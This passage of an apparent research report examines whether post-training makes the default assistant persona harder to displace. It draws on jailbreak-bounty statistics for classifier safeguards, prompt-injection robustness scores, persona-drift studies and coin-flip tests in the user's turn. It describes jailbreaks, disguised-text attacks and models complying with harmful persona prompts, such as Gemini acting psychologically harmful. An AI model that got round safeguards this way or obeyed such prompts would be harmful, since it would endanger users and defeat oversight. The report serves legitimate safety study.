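| System | Model it guarded | Compute cost (older system = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
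| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The savings in compute are very large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if attempts were independent, one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. The team also changed the bounty and the questions partway through the series. Still, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme broke the two-stage version with substantial effort and automated tools.

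Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 74.2% when Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that disguise text, to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The AI Security Institute's experts were looking for attacks that kept accuracy close to normal, so a universal jailbreak in the institute's sense is a more serious failure than a model agreeing to answer.

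The probe counts as an outer safeguard because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it depends on information from inside the network, which blurs the division between model and safeguards. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attacks, a probe reading Claude Sonnet 4's activations performed almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The network apparently represents the harm in many of these exchanges even when the model answers. A developer can therefore use this representation without making the assistant more likely to refuse.

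### Which layer did the work?

The time it takes to jailbreak a system depends on every layer of it. In a simplified version, suppose that an attacker makes independent attempts at a steady rate, and that each must first persuade the model and then get past the outer safeguards. Then

average time = time per attempt ÷ (*m* × *s*)

where *m* is the share of attempts in which the model complies and *s* is the share of those replies that the safeguards let through. The table uses invented numbers and one attempt per minute. All three of the newer systems take about seven hours to break.

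| System | *m* | *s* | Average time | Average time with safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 10% | 100% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Newer, only the safeguards improved | 10% | 2.4% | 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| Newer, only the model improved | 0.24% | 100% | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| Newer, both improved equally | 1.54% | 15.4% | 7 hours | 65 minutes |

An outsider using the chat window can't tell the newer systems apart by their average times. Switching off the outer safeguards makes it possible to tell them apart, but *m* still combines the effect of trained refusals with any effect of the assistant's character.

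The AI Security Institute's fortyfold increase can't be divided in this way, because the institute hasn't published results for the two systems with their safeguard layers removed. It links the progress to safety training such as deliberative alignment, to monitoring such as constitutional classifiers, and to companies' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Fixing reported attacks quickly can increase the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak without changing the model's character.

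Cunningham and colleagues compared old and new classifier systems built around different Claude models. They didn't think the difference in models affected the result much, because earlier work had found that the classifiers' robustness mattered most. If they are right, we can learn very little about the model's persona from the hours people spent attacking these systems.

OpenAI has published a more useful comparison for 2026. In its description of the release, it calls the refusals trained into GPT-5.6 the first boundary, with real-time checks, account signals and monitoring as further layers. For the system card, OpenAI tested the model without the full set of production safeguards, using attackers that adapted and escalated over several turns. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as recent predecessors, particularly GPT-5.5. By contrast, its cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more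 potentially harmful activity than those of previous models.

This resembles the row in which only the safeguards improved. The match is loose because the tenfold figure counts blocked activity rather than attack time, and because OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards also get in the way of legitimate users. OpenAI also calls the jailbreak results directional rather than definitive. Still, the results show that a company can release what it considers its most robust safeguards to date with little change in how well the model itself resists jailbreaks.

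Some tests run without safeguards measure capability rather than resistance. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed a simulated network attack for the AI Security Institute without the usual safeguards. This shows that the models could carry out the attack, but not how hard it would be to make them do so against their training.

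### Evidence that the models themselves have improved

Some of the progress has come from changes to the model itself. OpenAI's robustness training made GPT-6 Astra better at refusing cyber jailbreaks, which lowered *m* in the formula.

There is also evidence from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or tool output. OpenAI reports these robustness scores (1 is perfect) for successive models.

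| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in connected services | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stronger attacks through search and function calls | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | Not reported | 0.910 |

The improvement is large, and OpenAI presents it as greater robustness in the model. But the attacks were already known, so some of the gain could come from training on similar examples.

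Prompt injection is arguably closer to displacement than a request for a weapon recipe is, because the attacker is trying to change whom the model works for. A model that ignores injected instructions keeps part of the assistant's role. But it could do this by following a fairly narrow rule about which text has authority, and still adopt a different persona when a legitimate user asks. These scores therefore fit the outer-defence reading, as Astra's refusals do.

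### Why uneven protection matters

In Davies's example, jailbreaking the model took about five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful requests, with the same weights and default persona. A firmer persona should help on every subject that conflicts with its values, so if the persona alone accounted for the five hours, the other requests should have taken hours too. Ten minutes is therefore a rough upper limit on the protection the persona provided, assuming that both kinds of request conflict with its values about equally.

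That assumption is debatable, because some unevenness would be likely even if most refusals came from the model's character. A decent person would refuse to help with a biological weapon more firmly than they would refuse to write an insult, and a well-trained assistant might do the same. The AI Security Institute also points out that some harmful requests rarely have an innocent purpose, which makes them easier to block without annoying legitimate users.

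But if this protection came from the character's values, it should be roughly stronger for worse harms, and often it isn't. Grok 4.5 resisted expert-made jailbreaks better than Grok 4.3 only on biological weapons, yet a character that had come to abhor those would probably abhor other mass-casualty weapons too. The institute also found gaps within single categories, where models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. This uneven protection seems more likely to come from incomplete coverage by filters and refusal training than from the values of one character.

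The assistant persona may still have become harder to displace in general. Perhaps the attack that took ten minutes would have taken one minute a year earlier, and the much larger gains in biology have made this modest improvement hard to see. Attack times for the less protected subjects, measured across successive releases with the outer safeguards off, would be better evidence than the biology figures, but the institute has not published such a series.

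## Drift away from the default, and back to it, in long conversations

Most jailbreak tests involve someone trying to break the model, but a persona can also drift over a long conversation without an attacker. If developers have made the default assistant harder to displace, it should last longer in such conversations than it used to. Experiments also show that a model told to play another character gradually goes back to sounding like the assistant.

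### Bing in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025

In February 2023, the Bing chatbot declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose in a conversation that lasted about two hours. Microsoft wrote that month that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies outside its intended tone, and that the model sometimes mirrored the tone of the questions. The company then limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, and relaxed the limits over the following weeks.

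The limit was an outer safeguard that worked only by ending the conversation before the character had time to change. The episode is also not clear evidence of drift, because Roose had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", which invites a darker character.

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in ChatGPT, saying that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many messages give an answer that violated its safeguards. That October, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected because they were likely to go wrong.

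This is some evidence that the models themselves have improved. However, reliability here means responding safely to people in difficulty, and a model could do that even if its manner drifted a good deal. OpenAI also designed and scored the test.

### When two copies of a chatbot talk

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to answer in French or to be very cheerful. To test how well one copy still followed its prompt at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a test question. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that the text was French.

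Across 200 conversations, LLaMA-2-chat-70B followed its instructions significantly less well within eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's instructions, although it had seen only the partner's messages. The team also reports drift in GPT-3.5.

Li and colleagues suspected the attention mechanism, which determines how much weight the network gives each earlier token when it writes the next one. If a model spread its attention evenly, the share going to the system prompt would be

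share = tokens in the system prompt ÷ tokens in the whole conversation.

A 100-token prompt would receive 10% of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000. In the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, however, the share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one turn and the next. New text from the other speaker therefore seems to matter more than length alone. Drift and falling attention occur together, but that doesn't prove that one causes the other. When the researchers artificially increased attention to the system prompt, though, the model followed the prompt's instructions for longer, and its performance fell less than under two alternative remedies.

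An instruction faded in this experiment, but the default assistant is in the weights, where the length of the conversation can't dilute it. If Li and colleagues are right about the cause, that cause should weaken characters set up by a prompt but not the trained default. The partner's influence is more worrying for the default, since it shows that a model can pick up a manner of speaking from the conversation without being asked to.

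*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tested the default more directly, because its main experiment assigned no persona. In each conversation, two copies of a model answered 36 personal questions from a 1997 psychology study, on subjects such as friendship, regret and death. The team ran 20 conversations for each of nine models and used psychological questionnaires to look for changes. Larger models drifted more, and a model's size mattered more than its family.

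The replies suggest that the larger models more often drifted into answering as people with a past. Among the small open models, two of the ten main topics concerned being an AI, with words such as "digital", "designed" and "assist". No such topic appeared in the top ten for the medium or large models, whose topics included mothers, childhood and embarrassing memories. If so, questions that presuppose a life to talk about were enough to displace the default assistant.

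### Assigned characters that fade

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) studied drift back to the default persona. The researchers had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds each. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron. The longest conversations filled no more than about three quarters of a model's context window, so the character description always stayed in context.

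Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others were ordinary requests, such as for recipes or travel plans. With the ordinary requests, the models played their characters significantly worse by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they became significantly worse only in the final rounds.

The team also compared each model in character with the same model given no character (the default). As the conversations went on, the models' personality scores moved from their characters' scores towards the default's. The number of word patterns that distinguished the two kinds of reply fell by 41%. At first, models in character complied with harmful requests more often than the default did, but they refused more over time. Gemma 3 27B, for example, answered a violent question in Lestat's voice at the start but refused it after 102 rounds.

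In these tests, the same questions followed conversation histories of different lengths, so the histories must have caused the change. This qualifies the Assistant Axis study's finding that a model's position seemed to depend mostly on the user's latest message.

After long interviews, the models did not return exactly to the default. They refused harmless requests more often than they did with no character. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, first helped with a question about staging a massacre for a television show, but refused the same question after 102 rounds. Some refusals were in character. Gemini, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno, declined to look up Minnie Mouse's address, saying that Juno was nobody's personal assistant. A rising refusal rate therefore does not always mean that the assistant persona has returned.

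Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, give the clearest figures. With a model's help, they wrote 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, covering entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. They ran every script on three models under three conditions: no added prompt, a prompt for a sarcastic adviser, and a prompt for a cold, machine-like one. A judge model scored the resulting 90,000 replies from 1 to 7 on harm, negative emotion, inappropriateness, empathy and human-likeness.

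For each reply they calculated

distance = |score in character − score of the default at the same point in the same script|.

They averaged the first three scores for the sarcastic character and the last two for the cold one. The percentages below are calculated from their averages for the early and late parts of the conversations.

| Model | Sarcastic: early to late distance | Share of distance lost | Cold: early to late distance | Share of distance lost |
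|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 to 1.16 | 58% | 2.71 to 1.96 | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 to 1.12 | 61% | 2.61 to 2.12 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 to 3.65 | 4% | 2.97 to 2.51 | 15% |

All six distances shrank, but none came close to zero. Gemini stayed sarcastic almost throughout. In a separate test, the team told each model to be psychologically harmful to a user with a mental-health problem. Gemini complied in all 100 trials, GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the instruction in all 100, and every DeepSeek trial ended in a block or an error. Perhaps Gemini follows persona prompts more closely than the other two, whatever the prompt asks for.

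The shrinking distances may not reflect a pull towards the assistant, because the conversations ran in a sliding window that dropped older text, and the paper doesn't say whether the persona prompt always stayed inside it. If the prompt was dropped, some of the return would be expected. Gemini's continued sarcasm is slight evidence against this explanation, although a model can also stay sarcastic without the prompt by imitating its own recent replies.

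The default also drifted as the characters approached it, with 13 of the 15 series of default scores rising or falling steadily over the 100 turns. The cold character's distance from the default shrank about twice as much in mental-health conversations as in those about entertainment or finance. In the Assistant Axis study, however, emotional conversations moved models away from the assistant. Both results would make sense if distress in a user's messages makes almost any character warmer, which would bring a cold persona closer to the default and move the default away from its usual manner.

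In a smaller study, *Stable Personas* (2026), models that had taken on strong personas gave nearly the same answers about themselves at turn 18 as at turn 6, with an average change of 0.20 points. But observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed those personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona. Questionnaires like those Choi and colleagues used could therefore miss a change that a reader would notice.

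Assigned characters don't always weaken, either. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients through nine neutral exchanges, and the patients' symptom scores rose in four of five models. Healthy characters scored near the bottom of the scale, so the patients seem to have become more ill. But the models' scores with no assigned character covered nearly the whole scale, so it isn't clear whether the patients moved towards the default or away from it.

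### The agent that stopped being Paul

In February 2026, a personal AI agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as somebody else. The agent was always on, and a scheduled "heartbeat" message regularly prompted it to check for things to do. After several of these messages, its user greeted it on the chat service Discord, and it replied that it could not message him there. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*.

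He first guessed that repeated automated messages had gradually weakened the persona. But when he replayed the incident with the persona in the system prompt throughout, he saw no failures in 46 tests. The cause was a software fault. The program sent the description of Paul when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. The system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, while the conversation history remained.

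Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately, varying the number of heartbeats.

| Condition | Sessions with a failure |
|---|---|
| Persona prompt on every turn, 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 |
| Prompt missing after the first turn, 1 heartbeat | 10 of 10 |
| Prompt missing, 3 heartbeats | 10 of 10 |
| Prompt missing, 7 heartbeats | 7 of 10 |
| Prompt missing, 15 heartbeats | 10 of 10 |

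The agent's failures included denying that it had access to the chat, treating Paul as a third party, and answering a person with the code meant for heartbeats. One heartbeat was as disruptive as fifteen, so this was not gradual drift. The missing prompt was not enough to cause the confusion, since the agent showed none in 20 sessions where the heartbeats were replaced by a conversation with a person that was rich in references to Paul's persona.

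The change didn't always show in conversation. When the test message didn't mention Paul by name, none of ten agents showed any confusion, yet all ten said they were Claude when asked directly. Contradicting a confused agent restored normal conversation in 13 of 37 cases. But of 18 agents that had recovered this way, only one still spoke as Paul when asked who was talking, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the prompt. In *Stable Personas*, the models' self-descriptions outlasted their behaviour. Here, behaviour recovered but self-description didn't, so a test that uses only one measure could get the direction of drift wrong.

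Fraile Navarro connects the result to the pull of the trained default, and the replies ("I'm Claude, an AI assistant") fit that. However, the agent still had more than 27,000 characters of instructions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of another prompt written for Claude. It does show that the Paul persona was intact, because restoring his description mid-conversation brought him back in all five sessions. That recovery is hard to explain under the dominance reading.

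### Where conversations between models end up

Conversations between two models might show where a model drifts without a human user bringing in new, often practical, requests. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or another model. The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then looked at where the conversations ended.

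Copies of the same model moved from similar openings towards an end state typical of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an *attractor*. This also happened when the researchers removed the debating roles and asked for a neutral discussion. Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly commented on the conversation itself, Grok 4.1 kept arguing, and Nemotron agreed intensely.

To measure how separate these end states are, the researchers divide the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Every model scores above 1, which they take as a sign of separation. But this is a weak test, because

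average squared distance between two sets = squared distance between their centres + spread of the first + spread of the second.

The score would therefore exceed 1 even if two models' endpoints had the same centre, and it would be 2 if their spreads were also equal. Four of the eight models in the table score below 2. Gemini Flash's score of 4.08 is much more convincing. For the others, the differences in behaviour and the repeated runs are better evidence than the score.

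When different models debated, each tended to move towards its partner. Ko and Geiping measure this as

pull = (*m* − *a*) · (*b* − *a*) ÷ ‖*b* − *a*‖²

where *a* is the model's usual endpoint with a copy of itself, *b* is the partner's, and *m* is where the model ended in the mixed debate. A pull of 0 means no movement towards the partner and 1 means movement all the way. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, 0.27, and drew its partners into commenting on the conversation. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest at 0.67, although the reported results include only one partner for it, GPT-4o mini. Models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to either endpoint. Much of that could be ordinary variation between one piece of text and another, since nearly all random variation in 384 dimensions falls off the line between two points.

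The models ended in different places, so the end state can't be a single default assistant that they all share. It might be each company's own version of the assistant, with its habits exaggerated. Ko and Geiping didn't compare the endpoints with the models' ordinary replies to users, so we can't tell from their results, and a debate is also an unusual setting.

The most extreme example comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. As Ko and Geiping relate it, over 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, a state Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". They mention one possible explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. If each turn strengthened a tendency by 10%, it would be nearly seven times as strong after 20 turns. On this account,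 the drift comes from the assistant's own warmth and curiosity and requires no rival persona, yet it ends in behaviour that no user would recognise as a helpful assistant's. Even a very firm default would offer little protection, because its own traits cause the drift.

### One set of odds for both movements

The odds picture from the start of this report predicts both drift away from the default and return to it, so neither is clear evidence for or against the dominance reading. A persona prompt is strong evidence for a character. Practical requests are mild evidence for the assistant, since people mostly bring them to assistants, while intimate or philosophical messages are mild evidence for some other character.

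In this invented example, each practical request doubles the assistant's odds, and each intimate message halves them. The persona prompt normally multiplies the character's odds by a million.

| Model | Starting odds for the assistant | Intimate messages before the default is at even odds | Practical requests before an assigned character is at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1,000 to 1 | 10 | 10 |
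| Newer, firmer default | 10,000 to 1 | 13 | 7 |
| Newer, persona prompts count ten times as much | 1,000 to 1 | 10 | 13 |

If the assistant persona has become harder to displace, newer models should drift from it more slowly and return to it more quickly. If only one of these changes, the cause is probably something else, such as better instruction following. Researchers would therefore need to measure both in the same pair of models.

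Larger models drifted further from the default in Choi and colleagues' conversations, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models kept assigned characters better. A firmer default in larger models can't explain either result. More likely, larger models respond more strongly to context, such as a system prompt that assigns them a vampire character or a question about their childhood.

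Models' return to the default is good evidence that training pulls them toward the assistant persona, because it happens without anyone asking for the assistant and while the description of another character is still in the context. The pull appears modest. In Reani and colleagues' study, models took dozens of turns to move only part of the way back to the default. An interview format delayed the return for most of 100 rounds, and in Fraile Navarro's sessions a system prompt repeated on every turn prevented it completely. Drift away from the default shows that ordinary conversation can overcome the pull, at least in the models tested.

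### Successive releases on the same test

Almost none of these studies compare successive models from the same developer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared models of different sizes within a generation. Reani and colleagues tested one model per company, and Fraile Navarro deliberately used only the version involved in the incident.

Choi and colleagues are a partial exception, since they tested both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They chose the two models that drifted most, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, for a follow-up experiment, so GPT-4o had drifted more than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the default had become firmer, one would expect the newer model to drift less. But this is a single comparison between models from 2024 or earlier, in conversations where each model talked only to itself. The result may also reflect GPT-4o being better at answering personal questions as a person would.

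Ko and Geiping's debates include another pair from OpenAI. The newer model, GPT-4.1 nano, moved about two thirds of the way towards GPT-4o mini's usual endpoint, while GPT-4o mini moved about 30% of the way towards nano's. But nano belongs to a smaller class of model, so its size could explain the difference.

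## What post-trained models write outside the assistant's turn

Nearly all the tests so far use what a model writes in the assistant's turn. Post-training acts almost entirely on those turns, because in the standard method developers train the model only on the tokens of the assistant's replies and include the user's messages as context. If the assistant is one character among many, this training should leave the rest of the network's output much as it was in the base model. Assistant traits in user messages or non-conversational documents written by the model would mean that the character has spread beyond the turns developers trained. The dominance reading predicts that spread, so checking for it is the most direct test of that reading.

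The online essay *what would it mean if assistants are privileged* takes the persona selection model to imply instead that the other personas remain.

### Requests without chat formatting

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, without the markers that separate speakers in a chat. The model continued the sentence instead of writing a poem. It added the closing brackets and settings of a Jupyter notebook, a common format for Python code, as if the request were part of a data file. Base models often do this because they continue a text to fit a document in which it would plausibly occur. In the team's experience, the text that post-trained models write outside dialogues is generally very similar to a base model's.

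Text like a base model's can also appear in the assistant's own turn. When the user's whole message was a template placeholder, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python script. Marks and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Nasr and colleagues, who asked a chat model to repeat one word many times and eventually got text resembling its pre-training data.

A strong dominance reading predicts that Opus 4.6 would have written the poem, or at least sounded like the assistant. It did neither, which fits both firmer selection and outer defence, since no filter or refusal policy covers notebook files. However, this is one sample and a general impression, and a network could still know how to write a notebook file after losing the ability to portray a cruel or careless person. A more informative test would give a base model and its post-trained version the same openings of letters, arguments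 and stories, and compare the people who appear in them.

### A coin flip in the user's voice

In another experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a user message saying that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the assistant must do. The message stops just before the result, so the model supplies the user's next word. In one version, heads led to answering a simple probability question and tails to writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Counting only those two answers, the flip led to the preferred task about 99% of the time (88 ÷ 89).

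The team made 50 versions by pairing five tasks that the model prefers with five that it avoids, and swapping heads and tails. Sonnet 4.5 favoured the preferred outcome throughout the set, while its base model typically gave each outcome about a 50% probability.

Marks and colleagues list several possible explanations. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has taken on preferences that mirror the assistant's. The network may instead have learned to expect stories in which events go the way the assistant would like. On the operating system view, training has strengthened the assistant's traits in everything the model writes ("persona leakage"), but any goals still belong to the assistant.

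The coin flip is the best evidence so far for the dominance reading, because the assistant's preferences appear where the assistant isn't speaking. But those preferences could also leak into the user's turn under firmer selection, with the user remaining a separate character. The outer-defence reading fits the result less well, since nobody trains a model to refuse harmless words like "heads" and "tails". Safety training might still have taught the network to avoid harmful situations in general, and the experiment can't rule this out because the preferred tasks were all harmless and the others all harmful. A cleaner test would use two harmless tasks, one of which the assistant prefers.

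### Dangerous documents

Marks and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a numbered list of instructions for making a biological weapon, again outside any dialogue. The model changed the subject every time. They find that post-trained models are extremely resistant to writing certain kinds of extremely harmful content, no matter who is supposed to be speaking.

The outer-defence reading predicts varied text that breaks off on covered subjects, which is close to this result. Under dominance, we would expect the assistant's voice, perhaps declining to continue, and a change of subject doesn't clearly fit that. Firmer selection predicts the result only with an added filter on what any character can write, which the operating system view allows for.

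The finding shows that safety training can have a broader effect than it did in Llama-2, where Qi and colleagues found that it mostly taught the model to open its replies with a refusal. Sonnet 4.5 resisted even when it was not writing a reply. However, the team gives no base-model result for this prompt, so it is unclear how much of the resistance comes from post-training.

### The coin flip on open models

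Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the coin flip on three families of open models. Ten harmless and ten harmful tasks make 100 pairs, and each pair appeared in four arrangements, for 400 prompts per model. The measure is

bias = average of [P(harmless outcome) − P(harmful outcome)]

where the two probabilities add up to 1. A fair coin scores 0, and a model that always picks the harmless task scores 1. The four arrangements swap which task comes first and which one gets heads, so a general lean towards one word cancels out. For example, a model that always gives heads 60% scores +0.2 when heads leads to the harmless task and −0.2 when it leads to the harmful one.

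Base models stayed near zero, apart from a mild bias in Qwen 2.5 72B. Most of the chat models leaned towards the harmless task.

| Chat model | Bias | Probability of the harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.078 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.235 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.662 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.584 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.257 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.577 | 79% |

Nguyen reports that the bias grows with size within each family, except that Gemma 3 4B leans slightly the other way. The growth isn't perfectly smooth, as the two larger Qwen models in the table show.

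To check whether the bias comes from the assistant, Nguyen asked six of the chat models, in the assistant's own turn, which task they would prefer. They chose the harmless task every time, but by different margins, and the coin-flip bias tended to be larger when the margin was larger. The correlation across pairs was 0.46, so the assistant's stated preference accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the bias.

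A second check changed the assistant but not the user. It used small add-ons to a model's weights, published by other researchers, that make a chat model broadly malicious. The add-ons were trained on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice, but the user messages in that training were ordinary requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sports and finance add-ons moved the bias to −0.14 and −0.17, so the user's coin now favoured the harmful task. In Qwen 2.5 14B, they reduced it from 0.62 to about 0.11. The effect was weakest in the largest model tested, Qwen 2.5 32B.

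This is fairly good evidence that the bias follows the assistant's character. As Nguyen points out, the bias is hard to explain as something the model learned about users. Safety training contains many harmful requests, which should make a model expect more of them, not fewer.

The result is mixed evidence for the dominance reading. The assistant's traits do appear in the user's lines, but a small add-on can weaken or reverse them. In Qwen 2.5 14B, even an add-on restricted to a single direction removed about half of the bias. One would expect the alternatives to be harder to recover if training had erased them.

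The bias also appears late in the network. When Nguyen read off the prediction at each layer, the bias was near zero through the first half, and in the Qwen models it stayed there until roughly the last quarter. That looks to me more like a bias added to the user's words than the assistant replacing the user, but Nguyen leaves both possibilities open. The assistant may be a character with influence beyond its own turn, or training may have built preferences into the part of the network that predicts everyone. Nguyen suggests repeating the test on models trained into other characters, to see whether the user's coin also tends to land the way those characters would prefer.

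### The training stage that spreads the effect

OLMo is an open model family with published training snapshots, so researchers can make the same comparison stage by stage. Nguyen used it for the coin flip, and Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) used it in *From Simulation to Enaction* to study whether models recognise their own writing.

The researchers measured recognition through *entropy*, the network's uncertainty about the next token. Llama 3.1 70B's median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text. Raising *e* to these powers gives the equivalent number of equally likely options, about 1.02 for its own replies and 5.7 for web text. Its entropy was also lower on its own replies than on other models' replies to the same prompts, even when the researchers put the text in the user's turn or removed the chat formatting. The base model showed no such difference.

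| OLMo 32B after | Coin-flip bias | Recognition of its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | About 0.10 | Essentially none |
| Supervised examples | Still low | Only in the assistant's turn |
| Pairs of better and worse replies | About 0.40 | In the user's turn and in plain text too |
| Reinforcement learning | Unchanged in plain text, higher in the user's turn | Stronger everywhere, most of all outside the assistant's turn |

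*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds a similar pattern in an unrelated ability. Researchers insert a concept, such as bread, into a model's activations and ask whether it detects anything unusual. OLMo reliably detected the inserted concept only after training on pairs of replies. In Gemma 3 27B, the ability was strongest in the standard assistant format, but some of it remained when the roles were reversed or absent.

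Training on pairs of replies is also the stage at which Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering a smaller OLMo towards evil lost some of its effect. Learning from rankings of whole replies seems to generalise beyond the assistant's turn in a way that copying examples doesn't. But recognising one's own text isn't a personality trait, so much of this evidence concerns how far the effects of training extend, and bears only indirectly on which character is speaking.

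Asvin G. and Lindsey address character more directly, using eight personas in Llama 3.1 70B. The model was most confident, with the lowest entropy, when the default assistant both wrote and read the text. Entropy was only slightly higher when another persona did both. They conclude that the default is privileged "to an extent".

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found less sign of this. It trains a probe to read one persona's task preferences from the activations, then applies the probe to another persona. If the assistant lay underneath every character, the probe's errors should be biased towards the assistant's preferences. They were biased towards the preferences of the persona used to train the probe, with no special bias towards the assistant's. This is evidence against the assistant's dominance, though the bias may reflect the probe more than the network.

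### Writing as the user

The coin flip involves only one word from the user. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open models answer a question and then write the user's whole next message. A judge model classified each message by whether it was a real reaction to the answer.

When the models always chose the most likely next token, real reactions were rare on most tests. Many models instead repeated the question or kept solving the task. With more random sampling, Qwen3.5-27B's rate of real reactions rose from 0% to 22% on school mathematics and from 1.5% to 35.9% on hard science questions. Cutting off the end of the assistant's answer also made real reactions more common.

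This fits firmer selection well. The network can still write as the user, but this is seldom the most likely continuation. OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss models are a possible exception. The larger one reacted as a user only 0.1% of the time on school mathematics, even with random sampling, and Shekkizhar and colleagues take this to mean that it never learned to do so there. But the smaller one reached 47% on the hard science questions, so any failure to learn this depends on the subject. The study also includes no base models, and a network that repeats the question isn't necessarily writing as the assistant.

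A comparison with a base model suggests that post-training can make a model worse at simulating users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B and its base version simulate users who wanted help with writing. The base version matched real users more closely on all three measures. This is a preliminary result from one pair of models on one task.

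*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) compares GPT-4o, prompted to play a user, with a model trained to write users' messages. In opening messages, 74% of GPT-4o's words were unique, compared with about 94% for both the trained model and real people. The paper also argues that assistants make poor stand-ins for users because they adapt when a conversation drifts, while users hold to what they want. Of the evidence here, these findings come closest to showing that an alternative to the assistant persona has weakened. However, GPT-4o was playing a user on request, so the assistant's idea of a user may be what lacked variety.

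### Which features survive post-training

As far as researchers can tell, post-training mostly preserves the features that the network uses to represent people, which it should have changed if it had replaced the other characters. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders, which are used to find such features, typically work well on a post-trained model even when they were trained on its base version. They cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. These features often concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers of the chat format.

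Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o after narrow training had made it broadly malicious. The feature that most strongly controlled the malice also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. The narrow training had apparently drawn on a type of character the model had already learned in pre-training.

Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find too many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of a model's features are new, and that researchers can make sense of 80% of the inherited features but only 10% of the new ones. Then

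new share of understood features = (0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 5%.

A network that had changed a good deal would look almost unchanged.

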